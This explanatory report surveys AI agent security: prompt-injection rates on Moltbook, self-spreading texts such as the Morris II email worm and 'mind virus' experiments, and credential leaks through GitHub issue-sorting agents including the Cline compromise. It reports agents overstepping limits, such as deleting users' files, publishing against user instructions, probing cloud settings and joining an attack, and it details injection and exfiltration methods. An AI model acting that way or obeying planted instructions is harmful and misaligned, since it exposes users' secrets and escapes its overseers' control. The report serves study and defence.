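| Riegler and Gautam | Prompt injection | 506 | 2.2% |
| *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Injection attempts | Not compared | 10.1% |
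| 10a Labs | Toxic, manipulative and malicious posts | 41,793 | 18.3% |

The first two rows come from the same posts and comments, but the second count is nearly nine times the first. Differences in dates or sampling can't explain the gap, so it must come from what the researchers told their software to look for.

The results also depend on the method of detection. The project Failure First reports that Moltbook's most popular post matched seven types of attack when the project analysed the post's meaning, but none when it searched for keywords. A language model can classify posts by meaning, but it may also flag harmless rhetoric. 10a Labs acknowledges this problem for its manipulative class, which contains 29,449 of its 41,793 harmful posts. A security expert checked the malicious posts by hand, so the 1.5% is the more reliable of the lab's two figures.

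Repeated posts also inflate the numbers. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns on 31 January, with 7,179 posts in total, and says a single operator with two accounts was probably behind both. The first had 5,295 posts with a slogan about trading votes, and 4,999 of them appeared within one minute. The second had 1,884 posts that opened with a friendly greeting and then imitated a hidden system message, with fake commands to upvote posts and follow accounts.

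The second campaign alone contains 1,884 injections, nearly four times the 506 that Riegler and Gautam counted on the whole site. Their collection ended that same day, and some of the injections they found also asked for votes and follows, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. Part of the 506 may therefore belong to this campaign. Counting attackers instead of posts would reduce the campaign's total to one.

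Even so, injections were clearly far more common on Moltbook than on the web. The lowest rate in the table is about 1,200 per million items, compared with about 8 per million pages in the Common Crawl search. An agent that checked the site several times a day would probably have come across one soon, unless the site's ranking kept injections out of view.

Some malicious posts asked for much more than votes. One told agents to download a skill from a stranger's server into their own skills folder, which could give the stranger lasting influence over them. Another offered free use of an expensive model through the poster's server, which would have let the poster read every prompt and alter every answer. A third invited agents to join a project by running one command. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents complied.

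### Whether people ran the accounts

The main objection to these studies is that many of the "agents" may have been people. Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per owner. One person could create any number of accounts and publish posts directly by sending the site a web request. A researcher did so for Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* and found mostly spam and scams.

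The activity data suggest a mixture of human direction and automation. Zhang and colleagues found that posting peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that owners were often directing their agents. But the median time to a first comment was 16 seconds, too fast for a person to read a post and type an answer. The team also found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, in 13.7% of agents. These signs suggest a shared operator but can't show whether that operator used a language model or an ordinary script.

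Moltbook is weak evidence of what AI agents do when left alone. It became famous for posts about machine consciousness, a lobster religion and hostility to humans. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University examined the site's first weeks in a preprint, *The Moltbook Illusion*, and found no viral phenomenon that began with a clearly autonomous agent. It would be a mistake to treat the anti-human manifestos as evidence of language models' goals.

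The security findings hold up better. 10a Labs argues that a malicious post is dangerous whether an agent or a person wrote it, because the weakness is in the agents that trust it. That answers the objection for attackers but not for victims, because prompt injection doesn't work on a person or a simple posting script. If a script registered most of the accounts with no agent behind them, far fewer than 1.5 million assistants were at risk. The 17,000 owners are a better starting point for an estimate, although some of them will have had no working agent either. The thousand or so visiting machines that Zenity counted are the best evidence that a real audience existed.

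Machine authorship seems to have mattered little to the attacks. A short loop of ordinary code can publish 4,999 nearly identical posts in a minute, and a person could have written the essays about liberation. Moltbook was dangerous because machines read it, often with access to their owners' accounts.

### Verification and the site today

Moltbook introduced a verification test in early February 2026, after the two spam campaigns. The test is meant to be easy for software and hard for people, the reverse of the CAPTCHA puzzles on ordinary websites. According to a copy of the site's agent instructions on skills.cat, an agent that submits a post may receive a maths problem and must solve it before the post becomes visible. Trusted agents and administrators are exempt.

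The test is weak. 10a Labs notes that people can solve it by hand or have a language model do it, and then publish whatever they like through the site's programming interface. Passing shows at most that a capable program was involved, not who chose the words. A malicious agent can also pass as easily as a harmless one.

Claiming an account is a separate step that ties an agent to a person, who must confirm an email address and post a code on X. This is more useful against abuse because it gives the site someone to hold responsible. When Exame checked the site on 1 October 2026, Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000, or 7.3%, were verified and linked to a human. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts about 185,000 active agents in a dataset of more than 4 million posts. Neither figure measures the number of people involved, since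 one person may run several agents.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. The site's earlier terms made agents responsible for their own posts. DigitalToday reports that the new terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do. That gives owners a reason to supervise their agents, but an owner may now be liable for an attack she knew nothing about if her agent follows instructions in a stranger's post.

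Discussion on Moltbook has become more practical. Exame compared samples from the viral phase and from June to September, and found that posts about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, while posts about security and permissions rose from 6.8% to 13.8%. It also found 651 comments in which an agent had apparently published its instructions or a draft by accident. Some began with a note about what the user wanted. These comments are direct evidence that language models write at least part of the site on someone else's instructions.

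The site now recommends that agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours, so a malicious post can reach them sooner and is less likely to be removed first. Posting has also become much more concentrated. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in the June to September sample, up from 6% for the ten most active accounts in the viral phase. Three of the accounts that Exame examined posted about every three minutes, although the published limit is one post per half hour. An attacker who took over the ten busiest accounts would control about half of the new posts without access to the database.

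## Text that AI agents copy to one another

A text can spread without further effort by its author when one model repeats it in its output and a second model reads that output. Chain letters spread in a similar way, but each recipient has to decide to copy the letter, while a language model may copy a passage just because it contains an instruction to do so. Machine authorship matters more here than for a hidden sentence on a web page, because a model writes every copy after the first.

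### An email that copied itself

The best-known demonstration is Morris II, from *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024). It is named after the Morris worm of 1988, malicious software that spread from computer to computer on its own. Morris II is only an email, and it targets assistants that retrieve related messages from the user's stored mail whenever they draft a new one.

The email contains wording that gets the model to obey, an instruction to copy the whole passage into whatever it writes, and a harmful task, such as listing private details from the user's other emails. The attacker sends it to one person, whose assistant stores it automatically. Nothing happens until that person asks for a draft on a related subject. The assistant then retrieves the attack email along with harmless ones, and the model writes a draft that includes both the passage and the private details.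 Once the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it too, and the process can repeat. The private details go to the recipient, not the attacker, so the attack can embarrass people but is a poor way to collect secrets.

The team tested the worm only in a laboratory, on an email assistant they had written themselves, with 100 real emails from each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails per draft, about one reply in five contained both the copied passage and private data. In a separate test, the team made sure that every assistant in a chain retrieved the attack email. Copying and theft succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh assistant, and the rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth. The difference suggests that the main obstacle was getting the assistant to retrieve the email. The team had already made retrieval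 more likely by opening the email with Wikipedia's introduction to Enron, which made it resemble the company's other mail.

The one-in-five figure also depends on users sending drafts without reading them. Anyone who read one would find a block of odd instructions and a list of private details. In an earlier version of the worm, Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding instructions in an image that made the assistant forward the message immediately.

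The team also built a filter that compares the model's input with its output, since this kind of worm has to appear in both. The filter caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. A worm that the model rephrased at each step would probably be harder to catch.

### The arithmetic of spread

If each agent that adopts a text passes it to *k* others, and each of those adopts it with probability *p*, then each agent leads to an average of *kp* new adoptions. Starting from one agent, the expected number of new adoptions in round *n* is (*kp*)ⁿ. The spread tends to die out if *kp* is below 1 and can grow quickly if it is above 1. Epidemiologists call the same quantity for a disease its reproduction number.

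For example, if *p* = 0.2, roughly the success rate of Morris II, and each infected assistant writes to four new people before someone deletes the email, then *kp* = 0.8 and the outbreak reaches 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 mailboxes on average, including the first. If each assistant writes to ten new people instead, *kp* = 2, and the expected number of newly infected mailboxes doubles every round, reaching 1,024 in the tenth.

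The second outbreak can still fail by chance. For it to die out, each of the ten recipients must either not adopt the text, or adopt it and start a branch that itself dies out. If *q* is the probability of dying out, then

*q* = (0.8 + 0.2*q*)¹⁰, and so *q* ≈ 0.16.

About one such outbreak in six would therefore die out without intervention. With *kp* = 2, a defence that fully protected slightly more than half of the assistants, chosen at random, would bring the number below 1.

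Real networks differ from this model in ways that can help or hurt the attacker. People mostly write to the same few colleagues, so the number of new recipients soon falls, but a colleague who receives the text five times has five chances to adopt it. In the model, each host is infectious for one round, but a stored email can turn up in a search months later, after the outbreak seems over. An average value of *k* doesn't show whether one assistant writes to the whole company. *p* can be high for one language model and zero for another, so a text might spread through one firm's agents and stop at the next firm's.

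### Six agents on a coding project

Morris II depends on a mail store that keeps an exact copy of the text. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to persuasion. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic and the other two are in its fellowship programme, and the models they tested include Anthropic's Claude models.

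In the first experiment, six agents had 30 turns each to work on a shared software project. One of them received a seed, a set of instructions that gave it a belief and told it to spread it. This agent could only send messages to the others. The other five could write files, run commands, message each other and keep notes in a memory file. Before the end, they received a warning that their context was about to be wiped and had one last turn to write down what mattered to them. A language model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant the file clearly advocated the belief.

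The team tried two fairly harmless causes, the welfare of whales and of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over humans. The final seeds came from a model called Kimi K2.5, which produced variations. The team measured how well each one spread, and Kimi revised the best ones, usually for nine generations. The team chose Kimi because Claude models refused the task.

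The harmless causes generally spread on every model tested, although DeepSeek V3.2 failed to record AI welfare in its memory files. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. This comparison is somewhat biased against Gemini, because the team developed the harmful seeds on it. The team had first tried to develop them on Haiku and failed every time, so Haiku's resistance looks real, but it is harder to tell whether GPT-5.4 is also resistant.

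In the AI supremacy runs, Gemini agents abandoned their tasks and wrote scripts to keep their slogans in place. They often discussed isolating or "purging" agents that had not joined. In one of 20 runs, an agent later probed the settings of the cloud server it ran on.

Much of the apparent spread in these runs was the seeded agent persuading the others directly, because it could message all five of them. The team also tried a layout where it could message only one agent, which could then message the rest. The agent in the middle passed the belief on in some runs but usually did not, so infection rates were low.

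This is less reassuring than it sounds because the team developed the seeds in the layout where one step was enough, so it had little need to make them survive a second step.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents met, had ten turns each to exchange messages, and then lost their conversation history but kept their files. One file, SOUL.md, holds an agent's persona and standing instructions, and the software inserts it into the model's instructions whenever the agent starts running. If the second agent had saved the idea in its files, it then met new agents.

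Beliefs tended to change as agents passed them on. One seed began by promoting American dominance and ended up as a note about the agents' dependence on x86 processors and Linux. The seeds that lasted included an instruction to copy at least part of the text exactly. Kimi found this method by trial and error, and Morris II also uses it.

The team had more success with texts that contained a request for action. Two of these requests were to create a file advertising a joke cryptocurrency and to alter a programming tool so that it marked every file it saved. The other two texts led agents to delete files from a user's home directory, or to download and run a script from an unknown source. All four texts spread through chains of both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents.

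| Model | AI supremacy among six coding agents | Action texts along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as on Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |

Haiku rejected a manifesto about ruling over humans but deleted a user's files when a text described this as tidying a shared machine. The outcome seems to depend on how harmful the request looks to the model, so an attacker would naturally choose one that looks like maintenance. However, a text designed to steal secrets never spread on Haiku, though it had some success on Gemini.

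Agents that saved the text in SOUL.md infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with only 17% for agents that saved it in another file, mostly because those agents never mentioned it. Since 88% of infected agents had saved it in SOUL.md, the average infection rate was about 50%. By the rule above, such a text would keep spreading if each infected agent met slightly more than two new ones.

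However, these conditions suited the attacker. Most agents started with no task and a partner waiting to talk. Infection rates fell when the agents had coding tasks, because infected agents focused on the work and didn't pass the text on. They also fell when the agents were told that they were on a social network, which made them more suspicious of strangers.

The texts could also become more infectious without anyone redesigning them. In runs of 20 steps, agents sometimes altered the text before saving it, and some of the surviving versions infected the next agent more often than the original did. Some successful changes added the name of a trusted agent or a growing list of earlier carriers. The team wiped every file except SOUL.md between steps to make the changes easy to follow, so it is not clear that this would happen in ordinary use.

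### A paragraph of warning

The simplest and most effective defence was a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to SOUL.md to tell the agent that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass the request on is the sign of one. The action texts then stopped spreading completely. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its files.

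The team then searched for texts that would spread despite the warning. They ran the search for 15 generations against Haiku agents that had the warning, and Kimi could read the full conversations to see why each attempt had failed. None of the more than 150 texts spread beyond the first new agent. One version of the cryptocurrency text, with much subtler wording, reached that agent about 5% of the time.

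The warning probably works so well because a text that spreads by persuasion has to include a request to be copied. When this request was played down in the team's texts, agents stopped passing them on, and when it was plain, it matched what the warning described. A trait that passes between models without any visible request would not match the warning.

The warning also doesn't protect against ordinary prompt injection, which can tell an agent to delete files without mentioning other agents. In a few tests, a warned agent carried out the action and refused only to spread the instruction. The search covered only one model and did not use known jailbreaks, so a skilled attacker might do better than Kimi did.

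### Looking for spread outside the laboratory

No text has been confirmed to copy itself through several AI agents outside an experiment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the Morris II worm as proof that such copying is feasible, not as a worm seen on public email systems. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later project called AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through code repositories, was also a demonstration.

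Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts, dated up to 18 March 2026, from Moltbook, a likely place to find text that spreads between AI agents. They discarded half of the posts as part of a single token-promotion campaign, then used keywords and a language model to narrow the rest to about 2,000 posts, by some 400 accounts, that seemed designed to spread. One was an invitation for agents to post on a particular board and paste the whole invitation under everything they wrote from then on. Some agents did so, but seven accounts, which posted in sync and probably had one operator, wrote most of the resulting posts. When those accounts stopped, the others soon stopped too.

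The site's lobster religion was a partial exception, because posts about it continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down. Its installation command overwrote an agent's SOUL.md, so it could spread without the agent choosing to copy anything. Fewer than ten posts containing that command came from other agents, and some of those agents' owners may have just liked the joke. The search would have missed texts that used none of the expected wording.

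The team also built a small private copy of Moltbook but could not develop a post that would spread on it, even with harmless text. Some posts infected a first agent, but that agent's posts were too vague to infect another. The team did better with a script that rewrote SOUL.md when an agent ran it. The script spread from one agent to the next about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, but it did most of the copying itself, as a conventional computer worm does.

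The closest real events involved OpenAI's agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) summarises reports on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In another episode, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left around 18,000 posts on a public wiki, including answers to tasks and ways around restrictions. In both cases, agents wrote text that other agents could read and use. But nobody has established how the agents found the message board and the wiki, or whether one agent's bad idea spread to the others. They may have had the same inputs or found the same solution independently. A useful tip can also spread without containing any instruction to copy it.

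Wu and colleagues tested two parts of this process separately. They gave agents a half-finished harmful course of action, presented it as the agents' own earlier work, and told the agents to continue. Across four model setups, the agents then did harm in 40% to 95% of scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The rates would probably be lower if the text came in a message from a stranger, but they fit the finding about SOUL.md. Agents seem to trust a text much more once it is part of their own records.

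The other test, which concerned *k*, showed that the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a public testing tool, let two supposedly separate agent environments exchange data over a shared network. The researchers supplied the address, so they did not show that an agent would find the route by itself. Still, a developer who assumes that *k* is zero may be wrong.

### How limited the risk is

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk, which seems right for public networks. An attacker on Moltbook can reach every agent by flooding the site with posts, and so has little reason to spend weeks developing a text that agents will copy to one another. The researchers' connection to Anthropic is a reason for some caution, since the only model in the table that resisted everything is Anthropic's. But they developed their action texts mainly against Haiku,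 another Anthropic model, and reported that the texts worked. They published their code and transcripts, so others can check the results.

This conclusion is less certain for companies that run many agents internally. Only a few of those agents read web pages or outside email, and the ones with valuable permissions may be several steps away. To reach those, an attacker would need a text that agents pass along, and the chain experiment shows that such texts exist for some models. These texts would probably spread less well among agents that are busy with real work. The researchers also point out that cleanup could be difficult, because an agent that has been reset can pick up the text again from one that hasn't.

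## Secrets leaked by AI agents that read and write in public

A malicious text can do harm without spreading between agents if the first agent to read it has access to secrets worth stealing. Many agents with such access work on GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code. Anyone with an account can post messages on a public project there, and maintainers who can't keep up have started using language models to read and answer them.

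### How a bug report becomes a leak

Suppose a small project on GitHub receives more bug reports than its maintainers can read. GitHub calls these reports issues, and it calls proposed code changes pull requests. The maintainers set up a workflow, an automated job that GitHub runs on a temporary computer whenever a chosen event happens. Their workflow starts an AI agent for every new issue, and the agent reads the text, adds a label and posts a first reply.

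The agent needs a key to use the language model and a token to write to the project's issues. The workflow supplies both as environment variables, named values that programs on the computer can look up. This gives the agent access to private data, one of the three conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta. The second condition, exposure to untrusted content, is met when the workflow copies the stranger's title and text into the prompt. The third, a way to communicate with the outside, is the agent's public reply. If the issue contains an instruction to put the keys in the reply and the model follows it, the attacker can read them by reloading the page. The job's log can also leak the keys, even if the agent posts nothing.

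Opening the issue starts the job, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to ask the agent a question. He can also study the target in advance because, as Microsoft (2026) points out, the file that configures the workflow is in the public repository (the project's collection of files). By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from outsiders' copies of a project, but some maintainers override this protection, and it doesn't cover issues.

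### Google's issue sorter

In late 2025, the security company Aikido showed that this attack worked on the issue-sorting workflow for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, the sorting agent held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud access token, and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Its four tools only let it print text and view, edit, or comment on issues.

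Aikido's test issue began with a complaint about a login button and continued with text that imitated the project's instructions to the model. The model then replaced the issue's body with the Gemini key and the GitHub token. Limiting the model to a few tools did not prevent the leak because one of those tools could publish text.

The test used a private copy of the repository and dummy credentials, so no real Google keys leaked. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido also says the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) repeated the claim under a heading about firms "already impacted". The claim seems to mean that the companies had workflows of the vulnerable kind. Daelman describes no theft from them and says that only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable.

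### Three vendors, one method

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published a similar attack on three agents, developed with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers. He called it "Comment and Control", a pun on the command-and-control servers that criminals use to direct malware, because GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen keys. The details below come from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and the copy of Guan's post in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

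| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | What leaked, and where | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic key and GitHub token, in a comment and the job log | Blocked one command, expanded the documentation, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Gemini key, in a public comment | Added warnings to the model's standing instructions, paid $1,337 |
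| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden HTML comment in an issue | Four credentials, in a file attached to a pull request | Called it a known limitation of the design, paid $500 |

All three agents could run commands on the computer that held their credentials. Copilot was the hardest to attack, because someone at the project had to assign the issue to it and because GitHub had added three defences around the model. A filter removed credentials from the environment of any command the agent ran, but a command could still read them from the environments of the agent's other processes. A scanner checked each change for strings that looked like keys, but it missed encoded keys. A firewall blocked most outside addresses but had to allow GitHub itself, where the attacker could collect the credentials.

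Guan's results were demonstrations, and neither account reports a theft by this route. In response, Google added warnings but left the agent with the same tools. Anthropic blocked a single command and told Guan that the action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objected that other commands could read the same data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three companies published an advisory or registered the flaw in the public CVE catalogue, so maintainers of projects on older versions may not know that they are exposed.

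Two weeks after Guan's post, Microsoft reported a flaw in a related product, Claude Code Action, that supported his objection. Anthropic had put the agent's shell commands in a sandbox without the keys, but the tool for reading files ran outside it and could open a system file that listed them. Microsoft's researchers presented the task as a compliance review and had the model alter the key before printing it. This got past both the model's refusals to reveal keys and GitHub's scanner. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May 2026 by blocking access to such files.

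Microsoft began this research after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories, some in HTML comments that GitHub doesn't display. In one copy of a large documentation project, an outsider's "feature request" led an AI bot to propose a page with hidden code that would have stolen login sessions from the site's visitors. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test the text. Nobody has counted such attempts, but there are plenty of targets. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that the company Novee Security found further flaws in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's tools, and similar set-ups in over 100 public repositories.

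### The attack on Cline

The clearest real attack targeted Cline, an open-source coding assistant with millions of users, and began with a GitHub issue that was open for about five minutes. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers had added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run any shell command.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) explains why the danger was easy to miss. The workflow's GitHub token could read the code but not change it, and the only secret in the job was the Anthropic key. However, GitHub lets a project's jobs share a cache, a store of downloaded components that they can reuse. Cline's nightly release job used this cache and held the tokens for publishing new versions.

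An instruction in the issue's title got Claude to install a package, which ran the attacker's code. That code could not overwrite anything in the cache, but GitHub deletes old entries once the total passes 10 gigabytes, so the code could fill the cache with junk until the old entries were deleted, then add its own files in their place. When the release job next ran, it loaded those files, which gave the attacker the job's tokens. Unlike the other attacks, this one did not require the agent to write anything in public.

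Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no answer, even after several reminders. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes, but someone else had already exploited the flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reports that Michael Bargury recovered the deleted issue from an archive and dated it to 28 January. Its wording closely followed tests that Khan had left visible in a public copy of the repository.

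*Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), says that staff also made a mistake in the clean-up by deleting the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the stolen one. On 17 February, somebody used the stolen token to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw, the assistant program popular on Moltbook, and that version stayed up for about eight hours.

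LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, which is not a count of machines because automated systems also download packages. The harm was small. Cline found no other change in the package, and a researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. But whoever held the token could have published real malware just as easily. Until 9 February, the stolen credentials may have included those for Cline's editor extension, which had more than 5 million installs.

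Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. The same account had tested a repository that another company had set up for bug hunters, and the added software was harmless. Bargury's conclusion is plausible. There is strong evidence that the attacker copied Khan's tests, but weaker evidence that the same person published the package three weeks later.

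Cline has since removed its AI sorting workflows, stopped using caches in jobs that publish, and abolished long-lived npm tokens.

### A web page that drew out company data

The same kind of leak can happen outside GitHub, in an office assistant that can search both company files and the web. For *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), Rall, Bauer and colleagues from the University of Augsburg, the company Smart Labs AI and a third partner built such an assistant and measured how often one manipulated page could make it reveal a secret.

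Researchers tested an AI agent with a web page that showed part of Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence and contained instructions in white text on a white background. When a user asked for a summary, the agent followed the instructions. It looked up a code for "Project Alpha" in the company's files, inserted it into a web address, and requested that address with its ordinary tool for fetching pages. The request went to the researchers' server, which logged the code.

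The team wrote the instructions in 89 ways and produced 12 versions of each, including the original, for 1,068 attempts per model. Grok 4 leaked the code in 72.4% of them. The next most vulnerable models, Mercury and the largest Qwen3 model, leaked it in 29.1% and 28.3%. Half of the 28 models leaked it in at most 1.4% of attempts, and six, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never did.

Model size was a poor predictor of resistance, although the larger of two Hermes 4 models leaked in 0.1% of attempts and the smaller in 6.0%. Models from the same company tended to do about equally well, so Rall and colleagues credited training, in particular OpenAI's practice of teaching models to rank the developer's instructions above text returned by a tool. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it by varying the training.

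Disguising the instructions mostly made them less effective. The unaltered versions worked more than 12% of the time across all models, and versions in binary code or emoji did much worse because the models couldn't follow them. Some of the most successful wordings had been public since 2023.

Rall and colleagues suggest that real attacks would succeed more often than theirs, partly because an attacker can try repeatedly. But their set-up helped the attacker a good deal. They sent the agent straight to the malicious page, which a real attacker would first have to push up the search results, and the instructions named the exact secret to look for. The agent had no defences beyond the model's own training. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested, so the success rates are a poor guide to current products.

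A model that scores zero may still leak secrets. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would have about a 4% chance of getting through 1,068 independent attempts without a leak (0.997¹⁰⁶⁸ ≈ 0.04). These attempts were also not tailored to any one model, and tailored attempts might succeed more often.

### Leaks without an attacker

Coding agents also leak secrets when nobody is trying to steal them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the developer before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the approved command in a settings file in the project folder, along with any password the command contains. If the developer later publishes the project on GitHub with that file included, anyone can read the password.

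The security company Apiiro searched GitHub for these files and found public copies in 103,617 repositories, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. About 1.9% of those repositories (1,994) contained secrets, 2,539 in total. The secrets included database passwords, a cloud key with administrator rights and the login for a medical-records database. Most of the repositories belonged to individuals, but 63 organisations were affected.

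The 1.9% rate applies only to projects that had published the file, not to all AI-assisted code. It also doesn't show whether agents are more careless than people, who have long uploaded passwords by mistake. But the agent adds a new place for a password to end up, one that the developer may never open.

To prevent this, Claude Code sets Git, the program that tracks and uploads changes, to ignore the file. But it saves this rule on the developer's own computer rather than in the project, so copies of the project on other machines aren't protected. Common scanners also often miss these secrets because they search for the typical format of a key, and a password in the middle of a command looks like an ordinary word.

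AI authorship matters for these leaks, unlike for the attacks, where a person could have written the malicious issue. Cybernews reports a smaller count, 1,105 repositories with real secrets, which may reflect a stricter definition. In 539 of those, or about half, Claude co-authored the change that touched the file, so the agent that had stored the password also helped prepare the upload. Anthropic told Apiiro that it was looking into prevention.

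An agent may also publish when its user has told it not to. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that a model did this on public GitHub.

### Limiting what an agent can give away

Microsoft recommends that no workflow meet all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, and it expands the third, communicating externally, to include making changes. This expansion matters in the Cline case because the attacker got the publishing tokens by changing a cache.

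The easiest safeguard is to give the agent a read-only token. This would have stopped Google's issue sorter from editing the issue, and in Cline's case it did keep the attacker out of the source code. But read access can be enough for a leak. Levi reports in *GitLost* that an outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and make GitHub's Agentic Workflows pull data from its private ones. An agent that answers strangers should therefore have no access to private repositories. Microsoft had cited the design of Agentic Workflows as a model for isolating untrusted text, so even a system designed with this problem in mind can leak private data.

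The stronger rule is to keep secrets out of every job that outsiders can start, since an agent can't reveal what it doesn't have. The language model's API key is an exception, because the job needs it to call the model. Microsoft advises giving each workflow its own key, with as few permissions as possible and an alert for unusual use. This limits the damage if someone steals the key. Jobs that outsiders can start must also share nothing, not even a cache, with jobs that hold secrets.

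Projects that still want an agent to write replies can have a person approve each one, but the approval must come before anything is public. In the attack on Copilot, the stolen credentials were already in a public pull request by the time anyone could review it. The reviewer would also have had to recognise them in 158 kilobytes of encoded text. Approval suits an agent that posts a few short replies a day, but the maintainer of a busier one will eventually tell it to stop asking for approval, as Claude Code's users did.

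## Software packages that AI systems invent

In the attack on Cline, an instruction in an issue's title got Claude to install the attacker's package. An attacker doesn't need such an instruction if models already recommend a package that doesn't exist, because he can create a package with that name and wait for people or AI agents to install it.

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model suggests a package that isn't in the registry, the install command fails and the programmer loses a minute or two. But anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Once an attacker has registered the invented name, the same command succeeds and can run the attacker's code on the programmer's computer.

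Security researchers call it slopsquatting when someone spreads malicious code by registering a package name that language models tend to invent. According to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation introduced the word in April 2025. It combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering a likely misspelling of a popular package.

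People who never use a language model can also be victims. If someone publishes a model's answer in a project's documentation, the invented package name reaches everyone who follows those instructions, including other people's AI agents.

### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study, *We Have a Package for You!* They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. About half the tasks were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

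Import statements don't always show which packages a piece of code needs, because they name modules, and the package that contains a module may have a different name. Install commands are clearer, but they appeared in only 7% of the output. The team therefore also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones the original task called for. They then checked every name against lists of registered packages from January 2024. Of 2.23 million suggestions, 19.7% were not on the lists.

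Those models are now obsolete, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Two studies from 2026 give a more recent picture.

| Study | Models | Invented share of suggested packages |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Three OpenAI models | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Open models | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Five large models from four companies | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Eight models, some of them small open ones | 24.7% (Python only) |

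For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov put the 2024 study's questions to newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the answers contained at least one invented package name. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, did about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the old gap between open and commercial models has closed among the best models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) suggests that the gap remains for small models that people run on their own computers.

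The figures don't show whether large models have improved since 2024, because the methods differ. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while the earlier team got most of theirs by asking the models. Small changes in method also matter, since Churilov's own rates fell by about a fifth when he checked the names against the live registries and stopped counting correct import statements as inventions. The newer models may also have seen the questions in training, because they had been public since January 2025.

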